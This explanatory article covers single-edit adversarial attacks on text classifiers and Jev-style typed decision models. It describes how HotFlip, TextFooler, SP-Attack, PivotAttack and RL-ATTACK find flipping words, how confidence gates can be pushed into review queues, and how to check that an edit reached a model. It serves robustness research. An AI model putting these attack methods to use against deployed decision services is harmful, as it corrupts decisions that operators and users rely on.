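# Single-edit adversarial perturbations of text classifiers and decision models, and how to check that an edit reached the model

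## What a single edit is and how it travels to the model

A single-edit adversarial perturbation is a change at one place in a model's input that changes the model's answer but not the correct answer. In an invented example, a program that sorts film reviews into positive and negative receives "The plot is thin, but the acting is superb" and returns "positive". Someone replaces "superb" with "splendid" and resubmits the review, and the program returns "negative", even though the reviewer's opinion is the same.

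A single edit changes one place in the input. It can alter a word, a character, a phrase, the name of an answer option or the value of one field in a record, or it can insert a sentence. Single edits also occur without an adversary, for example when a spell-checker or a script reformats text. Security researchers care about them because someone who writes part of an input may be able to steer the decision. Developers care because if "superb" and "splendid" lead to different decisions, the model is responding to something other than what they wanted it to judge.

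The program in the example is a classifier, a model that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A decision model is any model that returns one answer from a fixed set, usually with probabilities, for software to act on. The code that acts on the answer can be a single line. *Understanding Jev, the new model everyone is talking about*, an article in Understanding AI, describes filtering blog comments with Jev, a commercial decision model, by checking whether the spam probability exceeds 0.8. A more cautious service adds a confidence gate, a rule that executes decisions above a confidence threshold and sends the rest to a person. If a wrong decision falls below the threshold, a reviewer spends a minute on it, but if it falls above, the service executes it without review.

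A flip is a change of the returned decision between the original and the edited input. Some flips are correct because the edit changes the right answer, as when "dreadful" replaces "superb" in a review, so robustness studies need edits that preserve the answer. *JevAdvBench* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of attacks on models like Jev, uses the natural test of whether a careful human would still give the original answer. The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack produces a wrong answer, normally counting only inputs that the model first answered correctly. If a classifier gets 90 of 100 reviews right and an attack spoils 45 of those, the ASR is 50%, which is easily confused with the accuracy after the attack, 45%.

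Most attackers in this literature have black-box access, meaning they see the model's outputs but not its weights or gradients. Access is called score-based if the outputs include probabilities and hard-label if they include only the answer.

Finally, the noise floor is how often decisions change, or go wrong, when someone sends an identical request again. Hosted models do not always return the same answer twice, so a flip rate means little without knowing the rate that would occur with no edit.

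### The margin

Whether an edit flips a decision depends on the edit and also on how close the decision was to begin with. The arithmetic is simplest for a two-class model with a logistic output. Such a model computes a score $z$ from the text and converts it into a probability of "positive":

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A score of $z = 0$ gives a probability of one half, so the model returns "positive" when $z$ is above 0 and "negative" when it is below. Suppose the review about thin plot and superb acting gets a score of 0.3, which gives a probability of 0.574. Replacing "superb" with "splendid" lowers the score by 0.5 to −0.2. The probability falls to 0.450, and the model returns "negative" instead of "positive".

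Now suppose a more positive review contains the same word and starts at a score of 2, which is a probability of 0.881. The same replacement again lowers the score by 0.5, to 1.5, and the probability falls to 0.818, so the model still returns "positive".

The margin is the distance between the score and the point at which the decision would change. It was 0.3 in one case and 2 in the other, and an edit flips the decision only if it pushes the score towards the other answer by more than the margin. In a real neural network, the push also depends on the surrounding text, so a word like "splendid" has no fixed strength. Because margins differ between inputs, an ASR describes a model together with a set of test inputs. The same model will have a much lower ASR if the test set is full of clear-cut reviews.

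The example also shows how score-based access helps an attacker. At a score of 2, a hard-label attacker sees "positive" both before and after the edit, so they can't tell whether the word mattered. A score-based attacker sees the probability fall from 0.881 to 0.818, so they know the word matters and can try fifty other substitutes, keeping whichever lowers the probability most. The drop is smaller farther from the boundary, though. The same push of 0.5 moved the probability by 0.124 in the close case and by only 0.063 in the clear one.

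### What a typed decision model receives

TypeSafe, a San Francisco startup, released Jev on 15 September 2026, and many imitations followed within weeks, including models from OpenAI, Amazon and Cloudflare. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026), a review of the first 28 papers on the subject, defines these models by their interface. A typed decision model (TDM) takes a state and one or more questions, each with a finite set of options that the caller declares in the request, and returns a probability for each option. It generates no text. The caller can define new classes with every call, whereas an ordinary classifier's classes are fixed at training.

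A request has several parts that someone could edit. The state holds the material to be judged, as plain text or structured data. The instructions contain the question. Each option has a name, which is a short identifier such as "billing", and usually a definition of what it covers. *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026) gives "invoices, payments and refunds" as a definition of "billing". In principle, the definition sets the rule and the name is only used to report the answer.

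*Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) gives an example in which the state is a support ticket from a customer whose app crashes on startup and who needs help today. The question is which team should handle it, and the options are billing, technical and delivery. Jev returns "technical", with probabilities of 0.03, 0.95 and 0.02.

That is a Choice question, one of three types. According to TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* to its documentation, a Choice returns the selected option, the probabilities and a confidence value. A Score places the state on a rubric of ordered levels and returns its position, the probabilities and a confidence value. A Noul asks whether a statement is true and returns one number between 0 and 1. The position in a Score is the average of the levels, weighted by their probabilities. *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model* (Copes, 2026) illustrates the format with a made-up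 reply in which level 1 has probability 0.1 and level 2 has 0.9, which gives a position of 1.9.

The margin can be adapted to all three types. For a Choice, Hu and colleagues track the gap between the probability of the correct option and that of the most probable wrong option, which for the support ticket is 0.95 − 0.03 = 0.92. For a Noul with a definite answer, the decision becomes wrong when the probability reaches one half from the correct side. For a Score, they accept any position within half a level of the reference level, so if the reference level is 2, a reply of 1.9 can fall to 1.5 before it counts as an error.

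Confidence is a separate number from probability, and anyone setting a gate needs to know the difference. *ThinkJev* (2026), which describes an independent model with a compatible interface, gives TypeSafe's published formula for a Choice with $n$ options:

$$\text{confidence} = \frac{p_{\max} - 1/n}{1 - 1/n}$$

The formula rescales the top probability so that an even split counts as 0 and certainty as 1. The support ticket scores 0.925. A gate at 0.8 confidence requires a top probability of about 0.87 with three options and 0.9 with two. An edit can therefore do damage without changing the model's answer. If it lowers "technical" from 0.95 to 0.85, the answer is still right, but the confidence falls to 0.775 and the ticket goes to a human reviewer. Hu and colleagues list this as a separate goal for attackers, since a flood of such tickets uses up the reviewers' time.

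Different people can edit different parts of the request. The customer writes the ticket and so controls some or all of the state. The developer normally writes the instructions and options, so an outsider who wants to change an option name needs another way to reach it, such as a service that builds its option list from text users submit.

The typed format does not protect against such an edit. Type safety restricts which options can receive probability, but not how the probability is distributed among them (*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, 2026). A flipped Choice is still valid output, so its format gives downstream software no signal to stop, whereas a generative model's error may produce text that breaks a parser.

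### From the request to the model

An edit passes through a lot of software before it reaches the model, and nearly all of that software can lose the edit or turn it into a different one.

The first place an edit can be lost is the caller's own code. A program that builds a state from a support ticket might copy the message body but leave out the subject line, or strip quoted replies and signatures. Edits to the omitted text never reach the model. A related problem occurs in Copes's sponsorship form example, where the state contains three fields but one question tells the model to look only at the description. An edit to the company name would still reach the model, but the model would be told to ignore it for that question.

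The program next serialises its data, converting it into a stream of text, usually in JSON format. If an experimenter adds a second field with a name that already exists, most JSON parsers keep the last one and drop the other without warning. Accented letters can also change. By default, Python's standard JSON library writes "é" as the escape code `\u00e9`. A program that decodes the JSON recovers the "é", but if a program pastes the raw JSON into a prompt, the model receives those six characters instead.

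Rendering is the step in which software turns the fields of a request into the one text sequence that the model processes. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026) reports that most open TDMs build a separate prompt for every question, made of the state, that question and its options. In the Decision models from the vLLM Semantic Router project, for instance, the prompt contains the context, the question type, the question and one block per option, in that order, and ends with "Decision:". Laya and Open-Jev, two open models modelled on Jev, write each option as its name, a colon and its definition. Azizi and colleagues found that another, VON, leaves out the option name, so renaming an option there cannot change anything. None of this is visible in the request. Nobody outside TypeSafe can inspect Jev's rendering, so researchers have only the returned probabilities to work from. TypeSafe AI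 has documented at least one substitution in *Jev*, its post on version 1.14.0, which explains that images enter a request by find-and-replace in the state, the instructions or the option definitions.

Many systems then normalise the text. They may lower-case it, collapse runs of spaces, or convert variant Unicode characters into a standard form. The uncased versions of BERT, a widely used family of text encoders, lower-case everything and strip accents, so the model receives the same input for "Refund" and "refund". Normalisation hardly matters for a one-word substitution, but it can remove an edit that only capitalises a letter or adds a space, and the experimenter then compares two identical inputs.

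Truncation cuts text that exceeds the model's limit. The original BERT has a limit of 512 tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text. Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs* put Jev's limit at 64,000 tokens at launch, and TypeSafe AI has since said it keeps the default limit low on purpose and lets callers lift it with a special header. When software trims an over-long input from the end, an edit in the last paragraph is lost. A sentence inserted near the top can also push the closing sentence past the limit. If the closing sentence contained the evidence, losing it can flip the decision regardless of what the inserted sentence said.

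Tokenisation splits the remaining text into those fragments, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is often a single token, but a typo may turn it into three or four, so an edit that a human would barely notice can be a large change to the model's input. Tokenisation can also hide an edit, because some tokenisers replace anything outside their vocabulary with the same placeholder, which makes two different rare symbols identical. Many services report how many input tokens they processed (the sample reply in Copes has such a field, with 210 tokens), so comparing the counts before and after an edit is one way to check that the edit reached this stage.

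A cache can bypass the model by returning a stored answer when a request is repeated, which saves time and money. If it matches requests by ticket number, or by a cleaned-up copy of the text that no longer contains the edit, the edited ticket gets the old answer. Even when edited requests do reach the model, a cache can distort the noise floor. Identical repeats all return the stored answer, so the measured floor is zero, while the edited requests vary as usual and this ordinary noise looks like an effect of the edit.

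The model behind the service may also change during an experiment. Copes requested "jev-latest", and the reply listed jev-1.13.0 as the model that answered. In its post on version 1.14.0, TypeSafe AI announced that "jev-latest" would switch to the new version within a week and that 1.13.0 would remain available for a while. An experimenter who sent the original inputs before the switch and the edited ones after it would be comparing outputs from two different models. Experimenters can avoid this by requesting a fixed version and logging the model name from every reply.

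### What a flip proves and what a null result leaves open

If a stage drops the edit, the model receives the original input again, and its answer can differ only because of noise. A repeatable change above the noise floor is therefore evidence that the edit arrived, provided that the cache and the model version are controlled for.

Jev's noise floor is low, though the figure depends on which changes are counted. Hu and colleagues found that 0.17% of correct decisions turned wrong on an identical re-run. Tang and Zheng cite two other studies, one in which 4 of 510 labels changed (0.8%) and one in which at most 1.33% of decisions changed over 300 questions. These two count any change, including a wrong answer that became right, and all three measurements come from different questions, so a later study can't use any of them as its own noise floor. Noise is also concentrated in decisions with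 small margins, which is where single edits succeed.

To check whether a changed label on a single input is due to chance, a tester can send the original and the edited version five times each, in alternation. If the original comes back "positive" every time and the edited version "negative" every time, chance is an unlikely explanation. Five positives and five negatives can fall across ten calls in 252 different orders, and only two of those (1 in 126) give each version a single, different label. Fresh calls matter even more when an attacker has searched for the edit, because each candidate tried is another opportunity for a chance flip. If each call had an independent 0.17% chance of returning the wrong label regardless of the edit, a search over 256 candidates would produce at least one such flip about 35% of the time.

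An unchanged output is much less informative than a changed one about whether the edit reached the model. The model may be robust to that kind of edit, the edit may have moved the score in the right direction but not far enough to change the decision, or the model may never have received it. To use invented but plausible numbers, suppose there is a 10% chance that some stage lost the edit, that an edit which arrives flips the decision 20% of the time, and that noise alone flips it 0.2% of the time. After a flip, the chance that the edit was lost falls from 10% to about 0.1%, whereas after an unchanged decision it rises only to about 12%.

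Returned probabilities help because an edit too weak to cause a flip may still change them, but they are rounded. Tang and Zheng report that Jev's probabilities have two decimal places. Suppose the earlier logistic model gives a very clear review a score of 6. The usual edit lowers the score by 0.5, which reduces the probability from 0.9975 to 0.9959. Both round to 1.00, so the reply is the same as if the edit had never been sent, even though the model received it and its output changed.

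One quick check is to make a drastic edit in the same place. If "splendid" changes nothing, the experimenter can try "dreadful", which ought to flip the decision. If it does, text at that position reaches the model, and the null result for "splendid" is more likely to reflect robustness. If "dreadful" also has no effect, the experimenter should suspect the software before crediting the result to robustness. The check works well for words but less well for spaces and capitals, because a normaliser that keeps "dreadful" may still delete a doubled space.

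## Replacing one word in a text classifier's input

Most attacks on text classifiers can replace as many words as they need. Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues (2024), in *Single Word Change is All You Need*, examined the output of three such attacks and found that many of the successful edits changed only one word. They then built an attack that changes only one word. Depending on the classifier and the dataset, it made the classifier mislabel 73% to 94% of the sentences it had originally labeled correctly.

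### How attackers find the word

The hard part is finding a replacement that changes the classifier's output. BERT's vocabulary has about 30,000 entries, so a 43-word news item has about 1.3 million possible one-word replacements.

An attacker who has the model's weights can skip most of it. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, attacked a classifier that takes in text character by character. They used its gradient, which gives the rate at which the model's loss $J$ (its measure of error) changes with each part of the input. The estimated effect of changing character $a$ to character $b$ at one position is

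$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

One forward and one backward pass through the network are therefore enough to score every possible character change. In one example from AG News, a collection of news items in four topics, changing "mood" to "mooP" switched the classifier's label for a story about Soweto from World (57% confidence) to Sci/Tech (95%). Most items needed more than one changed character, and successful attacks changed about 4% of the characters on average.

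An attacker who can't see a model's weights has to change the text and watch the scores. *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers* (Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues, 2018) describes a program called DeepWordBug that does this. One of its four ranking methods replaces each word in turn with the placeholder for unknown words and records how much the score changes. The program then misspells the top-ranked words, such as changing "Team" to "Texm", so that a model with a fixed dictionary receives the placeholder. Gao and colleagues compared four kinds of typo and found little difference between them, as one would expect if the model receives the same placeholder every time.

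DeepWordBug cut the accuracy of a word-level neural network on AG News from 90.5% to 24.8%. However, it could make up to 30 character edits per item, and items average about 41 words, so it could misspell most of the words.

TextFooler, the best known of the black-box methods, replaces words with synonyms. To find the words that matter, Jin, Jin and colleagues (2020), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, delete each word $w_i$ from the text $X$ and measure the drop in the score $F_Y$ of the correct class $Y$:

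$$I_{w_i} = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w_i})$$

If deleting a word changes the classifier's answer, TextFooler adds the rise in the new class's score to that word's importance score. It then goes down the ranking, skipping function words such as "the". For each word, it collects up to 50 near-synonyms, drops those with a different part of speech and those that change the sentence's meaning too much (by an automatic measure), and tries the rest. If any of them flips the decision, TextFooler returns the version most similar to the original sentence. If none does, it keeps the substitute that lowers the original class's score most and moves on to the next word.

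Most of TextFooler's effect comes from how it ranks the words to replace. On short movie reviews from the MR dataset, it cut BERT's accuracy from 86.0% to 11.5%, but when Jin and colleagues picked the same number of words at random, accuracy fell only to 68.3%. TextFooler replaced about a sixth of the words, or three to four in a 20-word review, and used 166 queries on average.

### Kappa and rho

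Xu and colleagues wanted to measure how exposed a classifier is to single replacements, independently of any one attack. Let $D^+$ be the training sentences that the classifier $f$ gets right, and $V$ its vocabulary. For a sentence $x$ and a word $w$, let $S(x,w)$ be all the sentences that result from putting $w$ in place of one word of $x$. The flip capability of a word, kappa, is the share of sentences that the word can flip from at least one position:

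$$\kappa(w) = \frac{|\{(x,y)\in D^+ : \exists\, x'\in S(x,w),\ f(x')\neq y\}|}{|D^+|}$$

The robustness of the classifier, rho, is the share of all sentence-word pairs in which no position produces a flip. It equals one minus the average kappa:

$$\rho(f) = 1 - \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{w\in V}\kappa(w)$$

Both are easy to compute for a toy classifier that adds up word weights and returns "positive" if the total is above 0. "Superb" has weight 2, "good" and "moving" have 1, "dull" and "weak" have −1, "mess" has −2, and the other words in the four sentences have 0. The possible replacements are "solid" (1.5), "quiet" (−0.5) and "slow" (−1.5).

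| Sentence and score | solid | quiet | slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superb and moving film (3) | no flip | no flip | flip |
| A good plot (1) | no flip | flip | flip |
| The script is dull (−1) | flip | no flip | no flip |
| A weak, dull mess (−4) | no flip | no flip | no flip |
| **Kappa** | 1/4 | 1/4 | 2/4 |

In the first row, replacing "superb" with "slow" lowers the score from 3 to −0.5, while replacing it with "quiet" lowers it only to 0.5. Eight of the twelve pairs never flip, so rho is 8/12, or 0.67. Rho also equals one minus the average of the three kappas.

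An attacker with these three words can flip three of the four sentences, an ASR of 75%. Adding 27 words that never flip a sentence raises rho to 116/120, or 0.97, but the attacker can still flip the same three sentences. Because rho averages over all words while ASR counts a sentence if any word flips it, a high rho is weak evidence of robustness against an attacker who can search for words that work.

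Another problem is that kappa and rho don't check whether an edit changes the text's meaning, so they count correct flips as failures. Two of the toy classifier's four flips are correct, because "The script is solid" is praise and "A slow plot" is a complaint. Even a perfect sentiment classifier would make such flips, so it would score below 1 on rho.

Computing the exact values for BERT took Xu and colleagues 197 GPU hours on AG News and 115 on MR. Rho was 90.9% on AG News and 83.8% on MR. Even at 90.9%, about 2,700 words in a 30,000-word vocabulary can flip the average news item when substituted at some position. Most words could flip some texts. On AG News, 95% of the vocabulary could each flip at least 6.5% of the items, and on MR at least 12.4% of the reviews. The strongest 0.1%, around 30 words, could each flip as much as 38.7% of the items and 49.4% of the reviews.

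For routine use, they estimate both measures with a method similar to HotFlip. It masks each position in a sentence in turn and uses the gradient there to compute an approximate score for every word in the vocabulary. It then tests the highest-scoring replacements on the real classifier and stops after a fixed number of consecutive failures. A second round tests words that have already flipped many other sentences of the same class. Because the method can miss flips but never counts a false one, its estimates of kappa are, if anything, too low and its estimates of rho too high. For the two BERT classifiers, it estimated rho at 91.5% and 86.4%, while the exact values were 90.9% and 83.8%.

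### SP-Attack

SP-Attack turns the kappas into an attack:

1. Estimate kappa for the whole vocabulary and keep the 50 highest-scoring words.
2. Put each of the 50 words in every position of the target sentence. A 43-word item gives 2,150 candidates.
3. Send candidates to the classifier until 50 of them have flipped the decision or none are left.
4. Return the flip with the best combination of similarity and fluency.

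The score in the last step is $3\cos(H(x'),H(x)) - 20\,\mathrm{PPL}(x')/\mathrm{PPL}(x)$. $H$ is the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that maps similar sentences to similar vectors, and PPL is perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under a language model. An attack counts as a success only if the cosine similarity exceeds 0.8.

SP-Attack is not a black-box attack because its first step needs gradients, though the other steps need only the classifier's answer. Xu and colleagues imagine an insider who works out the 50 words and leaks them to outsiders.

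They compared it with TextFooler and with BAE and CLARE, which use a language model to suggest words that suit the context. These are the results against BERT, in per cent:

| Attack | ASR, AG News | One-word share | ASR, MR | One-word share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 65.2 | 17.0 | 72.4 | 49.2 |
| BAE | 19.3 | 35.8 | 41.3 | 66.6 |
| CLARE | 84.4 | 38.6 | 90.0 | 66.2 |
| SP-Attack | 82.7 | 100 | 93.5 | 100 |

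Multiplying the columns gives the rate at which each attack succeeded with a single word. On AG News, with the same type of classifier, this is about 11% for TextFooler, 33% for CLARE and 83% for SP-Attack. The classifier was already vulnerable to single-word changes, but the older attacks mostly missed this because they weren't designed to find it. TextFooler tries near-synonyms of one word before moving to the next, whereas SP-Attack can put any one of 50 unusually potent words in any position. Over eight combinations of dataset and classifier (BERT and its smaller relative DistilBERT), SP-Attack matched or beat the best multi-word attack about half the time, beating it in four.

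There is little risk here that an edit never reached the model or that random variation changed the output, because the researchers ran the classifiers themselves and such classifiers normally give the same output for the same input.

### SP-Defense and its cost

SP-Defense retrains the classifier on sentences with one word replaced and the original label kept. For half of each training batch, it uses the gradient to choose the replacement expected to hurt the classifier's performance most. The other half mixes original sentences, sentences with a random replacement word, and sentences with a replacement word that is much more common in another class.

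*Single Word Change Is All You Need* (Xu, Alnegheimish and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the study, gives the defence's average reduction in SP-Attack's ASR as 30.4% for BERT and 21.2% for DistilBERT, meaning percentage points. The effect varied widely. For BERT on AG News, the ASR fell from 82.7% to 33.7%. For DistilBERT on MR, it went from 73.2% to 73.4%, even though rho on the training sentences rose from 85.6% to 99.8%. At 99.8%, about 60 words can still flip the classification of the average training sentence, and rho on test sentences was only 79.6%.

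The defense's drawbacks seem small. Accuracy on unedited text changed by between −1.3 and +0.6 points, and the defended classifier runs as fast as before. Training takes another 20,000 batches after the original 20,000, plus the work of computing the replacements. Multi-word attacks also became less successful in 20 of 24 comparisons.

Clean accuracy may not reflect all the harm the defence does, though. The defence trains the classifier to keep its answer when a word typical of another class appears, but in a short review that word can change the reviewer's verdict. A classifier could learn to give too little weight to "dreadful" with almost no drop in accuracy on an ordinary test set, which contains few pairs of reviews that differ by only one word.

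### Black-box attacks in 2026

Researchers have also tried word substitution on Jev, a commercial service. Such services give outsiders no gradients and may charge for every query, so newer attacks are designed to use far fewer queries.

*PivotAttack* (Liang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hard-label attack that starts from the original text and looks for a small set of words that keeps the model's decision the same. Many earlier hard-label attacks started from a heavily altered text that the model already got wrong and worked back towards the original, which takes many queries. PivotAttack keeps a candidate set of words intact, disturbs the rest of the text, and counts how often the decision stays the same. If this happens at least 85% of the time, it accepts the set as the "pivot" and replaces its words with near-synonyms. In one review, "great" and "character" together were enough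 to keep the decision the same, but "great" alone was not. A bandit algorithm chooses which candidate set to test next, and may use 80 of the 100 queries allowed per text.

The statistical guarantee for this selection is weak at the reported settings, although the paper describes the selection as statistically rigorous. A tolerance of 0.9 and an error parameter of 0.85 guarantee only that the chosen set comes within 0.9 of the best one, on a scale from 0 to 1, with a probability of at least 15%. An ablation also suggests that the selection adds little, since choosing the pivot set at random lowered ASR on MR against an older recurrent network only from 50.6% to 46%.

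PivotAttack doesn't fix the number of words it can change. It skips candidates that change more than a certain share of the words, and that share depends on how many queries remain. On short texts it stays close to a single edit. On MR it changed 5% to 6% of the words, or about one word in an 18-word review. Liang and colleagues also attacked small language models used as classifiers, some fine-tuned for the task and some "zero-shot", meaning they were given only a prompt.

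| Classifier | ASR, MR | ASR, Yelp | ASR, Yahoo |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 47.5% | 9.7% | 39.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, fine-tuned | 32.1% | 3.9% | 46.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, zero-shot | 44.1% | 16.1% | 93.5% |
| Gemma 3-1B, zero-shot | 62.2% | 39.8% | 88.7% |

The 93.5% on Yahoo is the most striking result but probably the least informative. The task has ten topics, and zero-shot Qwen2.5 classified only 23.7% of the original questions correctly. Its few correct answers probably had small margins, so almost any edit could change them. Yelp reviews average 133 words, so 100 queries are not enough to test each word even once, which partly explains the low Yelp figures. On MR, where reviews are short and the fine-tuned Qwen2.5 is 97% accurate, about a third of the attacks still succeeded. The best earlier attack succeeded 30.0% of the time there under the same query limit, so the improvement is modest.

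*RL-ATTACK* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains a small part of a BERT model to propose replacement tokens, rewarding it by how far each proposal lowers the target classifier's confidence in the correct answer. To attack a text, it ranks the tokens by deletion, much as TextFooler does, and tries up to 40 proposals for each of the top three. It therefore changes at most three tokens, and one is often enough. In the paper's opening example, replacing a full stop with the letter "g", so that a sentence ended in "peopleg", changed BERT's prediction from "entailment" at 92% confidence to "neutral" at 58%.

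The task there is natural language inference, in which the model decides whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The attack reduced BERT's accuracy to 2.0% on the SNLI dataset and to 0.9% and 0.8% on the two halves of MultiNLI, using 13 to 16 queries per text. TextFooler used 60 to 86 queries and reduced accuracy to between 4.0% and 9.6%. The second sentence in SNLI averages eight words, so if ranking takes one query per word, the attacker typically needs about five proposals.

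RL-ATTACK's reported query count leaves out the queries used in training, which would matter against a paid service. The training added little, since an untrained BERT making the proposals already brought accuracy down to between 2.1% and 5.7%. The reported edit sizes are hard to compare because they probably use different text lengths. Chen and colleagues report that RL-ATTACK changes 5.1% of tokens on SNLI, but changing one word out of eight is already 12.5%, so they were probably counting both sentences. The 18.5% they list for TextFooler matches the figure from Jin and colleagues, who give the text length as eight words.

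The other half of the RL-ATTACK paper concerns refusals in generative models, where the newest target was the hardest to attack.

### Does the substitute keep the correct label?

All of these success rates are valid only if the edits left the correct answer unchanged, and most of the methods rely on an automatic check for this. RL-ATTACK has almost no such check. Its reward includes a term for similarity of meaning, but Chen and colleagues gave the adversarial term a weight of 1 in these experiments, which leaves the similarity term with a weight of 0. They also acknowledge that the method does not enforce grammar.

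The attack success rate (ASR) depends heavily on how strict the similarity check is. Jin and colleagues cut BERT's accuracy on AG News from 94.2% to 12.5%, an ASR of 87%, but their altered texts had an average similarity of only 0.57. Xu and colleagues required a similarity above 0.8 and got an ASR of 65.2% with the same attack on the same dataset. They trained their own BERT, so the threshold may not explain the whole difference.

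Even a strict similarity threshold is a poor test of whether an edit preserves the meaning of a long text. When Liang and colleagues compared six attacks on Yelp reviews, the average similarities all fell between 99.3% and 99.5%, because changing a couple of words out of 133 barely moves the vector for the whole review. Changing "good" to "bad" might well pass the threshold. Similarity filters make other errors on short texts. For example, TextFooler's filter accepted "affective" as a substitute for "expressive" in a line about animated faces.

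Human judgments are therefore better evidence. Xu and colleagues asked annotators whether the altered sentence still had its original label:

| Attack | Label kept, AG News | Label kept, MR |
|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 80% | 69% |
| CLARE | 82% | 83% |
| SP-Attack | 87% | 93% |

A substitute that passes the automatic check usually keeps the correct label, but not always. If the judged sentences are typical, excluding edits that change the correct label lowers SP-Attack's attack success rate against BERT from 82.7% to about 72% on AG News and from 93.5% to about 87% on MR, which are still very high rates for changing one word.

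The human figures are also unreliable. For TextFooler on MR, Jin and colleagues found that 92% of the labels agreed before and after the attack, while Xu and colleagues found 69%. The two teams attacked different classifiers and asked different questions, which may explain some of the gap, but Jin and colleagues were also judging their own attack and Xu and colleagues a rival's. Liang and colleagues ran a study with ten students, but it tested whether people could predict which words the attack would pick and did not measure label agreement.

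People also disagree with the official labels of unedited texts. When Ebrahimi and colleagues had crowd workers classify AG News items, median accuracy was 87.5% on the originals and 85.7% on the versions with altered characters. Some of the 13% of AG News items that SP-Attack seems to have spoiled may therefore have labels that people would have disagreed with even without the edit. A label check needs a control group of unedited texts, just as a flip rate needs a noise floor.

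One could instead allow only real synonyms. When Ebrahimi and colleagues adapted HotFlip to words, they required the new word to be highly similar to the old one and the same part of speech, and they left function words unchanged. They found successful one- or two-word attacks for only 41 movie-review sentences, 2% of those the classifier had got right. SP-Attack reached 82.1% on sentences from the same source. The classifiers were different, but much of the gap probably comes from the synonym requirement, since SP-Attack compares whole sentences and doesn't check whether the two words mean the same thing.

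That looser comparison is sometimes justified. Xu and colleagues noticed that existing attacks repeatedly got business stories classified as technology by inserting the word "online". The word is not a synonym of anything in the story, but most readers would still call the story business news. A strict synonym rule would reject edits like this one even though the correct label stays the same.

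## Spaces, typos and formatting in questions to language models

A doubled space or a mistyped letter rarely changes what a question means, so these edits avoid most of the disputes about synonyms. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) describes a software library for making such edits and lists twelve cases in which they turned a language model's correct answer into a wrong one.

### The perturber library and its twelve flips

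The library has 68 edits in 11 families. Some add typos, stretch letters or drop apostrophes. Others change capitals, line breaks or quotation marks, or reorder the properties in a JSON schema. Each call applies one kind of edit to one text. The same text, settings and random seed always give the same result, except for edits that a language model writes, such as paraphrases. Researchers usually write their own edits, so two papers that both report on "typos" may have tested quite different edits.

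Some edits change a text's meaning. Tran had Llama-3.3-70B compare texts before and after editing, and it rated the two versions as equivalent for all the formatting edits but only 74% of the word-level ones. These figures are rough because the test used six source texts.

The twelve flips come from ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. Tran edited only the question and kept the answer choices identical, byte for byte. The models didn't write an answer. Instead, software computed how probable each choice $a$ was as a continuation of the question $q$, adjusted for length, and took the highest-scoring choice as the answer:

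$$\hat a=\arg\max_a \frac{\log P(a\mid q)}{\mathrm{length}(a)}$$

Here are three of the cases:

| Original question | Edited question | Answer before | Answer after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is a chemical change? | hWahc is a chemical change? | frying an egg | crushing a piece of bread |
| Which is a renewable resource? | Which isss aaaa renewable resource? | trees | aluminum |
| Which of the following is NOT a form of precipitation? | the same question, with "off" in place of the first "of" | wind | snow |

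These cases are selected illustrations, so they can't be used to estimate a rate. Tran took three for each of four kinds of edit from a larger study that is still in progress, and doesn't name the models that produced them. Few of the twelve are strictly single edits. The "off" question in the table is one, but most of the others change more than one place, as "isss aaaa" does, and "hWahc" has several typos in one word.

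### What a doubled space does to the tokens

GPT-2's tokeniser is public and shows what happens. It first cuts the text into words and punctuation marks, and each word keeps one space in front of it. It then builds each piece out of characters by applying a fixed list of merges. One of Tran's questions becomes seven tokens, with a dot standing for a space:

`Which` `·statement` `·concerning` `·metals` `·is` `·correct` `?`

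If someone doubles the spaces after "Which" and "is", each spare space becomes a token of its own:

`Which` `·` `·statement` `·concerning` `·metals` `·is` `·` `·correct` `?`

Tran reports the same change, from 7 tokens to 9, in an example with doubled spaces. Every word keeps its token, but later words shift by one or two positions, and the model has to process two bare spaces that rarely occur mid-sentence. BERT's tokeniser, by contrast, discards the extra spaces.

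A typo changes the token sequence more. GPT-2's vocabulary contains "metals" but not "mteals", so the tokeniser builds the misspelling from shorter tokens, and the token for "metals" disappears. Replacing "of" with "off" swaps one whole token for another. In Tran's example of such a swap, the count stays at 20, so comparing token counts can't detect it.

A typo therefore changes both the length of the input and the identity of its tokens. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, tried to separate the two effects on 500 school maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, using Llama-3.1-8B:

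| Version of the problem | Average tokens | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 59 | 69.4% |
| Fillers such as "um" | 63 | 68.6% |
| Neutral padding words | 62 | 66.2% |
| Wrong-key typos | 62 | 64.2% |
| Swapped letters | 62 | 68.2% |

The fillers added the most tokens but did little harm, which suggests that length is not the cause. But wrong-key typos lowered accuracy by only two points (ten problems) more than padding of the same length, and swapped letters did less harm than the padding. A regression over 4,160 examples gives better evidence, because the strongest single predictor of a right answer turning wrong was how much the edit had broken up the tokens. The size of the effect is less certain, since the same model lost 18 points to wrong-key typos in the main experiment and only 5 in this one.

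### Flips that mean accuracy hides

Suppose a model answers 70 of 100 questions correctly. After an edit, 8 of those 70 answers become wrong and 8 of the other 30 become right. Accuracy is still 70%, but 16 answers have changed between right and wrong, and 11% of the originally correct answers are now wrong. If three other wrong answers change but stay wrong, 19 answers have changed in total, a flip rate of 19%.

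*Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) sets out the bookkeeping. Let $n_{CW}$ be the number of answers that go from correct to wrong, $n_{WC}$ the number that go the other way, and $n_{WW}$ the number that switch between wrong options. Over $N$ questions,

$$\Delta\mathrm{acc}=\frac{n_{WC}-n_{CW}}{N},\qquad \text{flip rate}=\frac{n_{CW}+n_{WC}+n_{WW}}{N}$$
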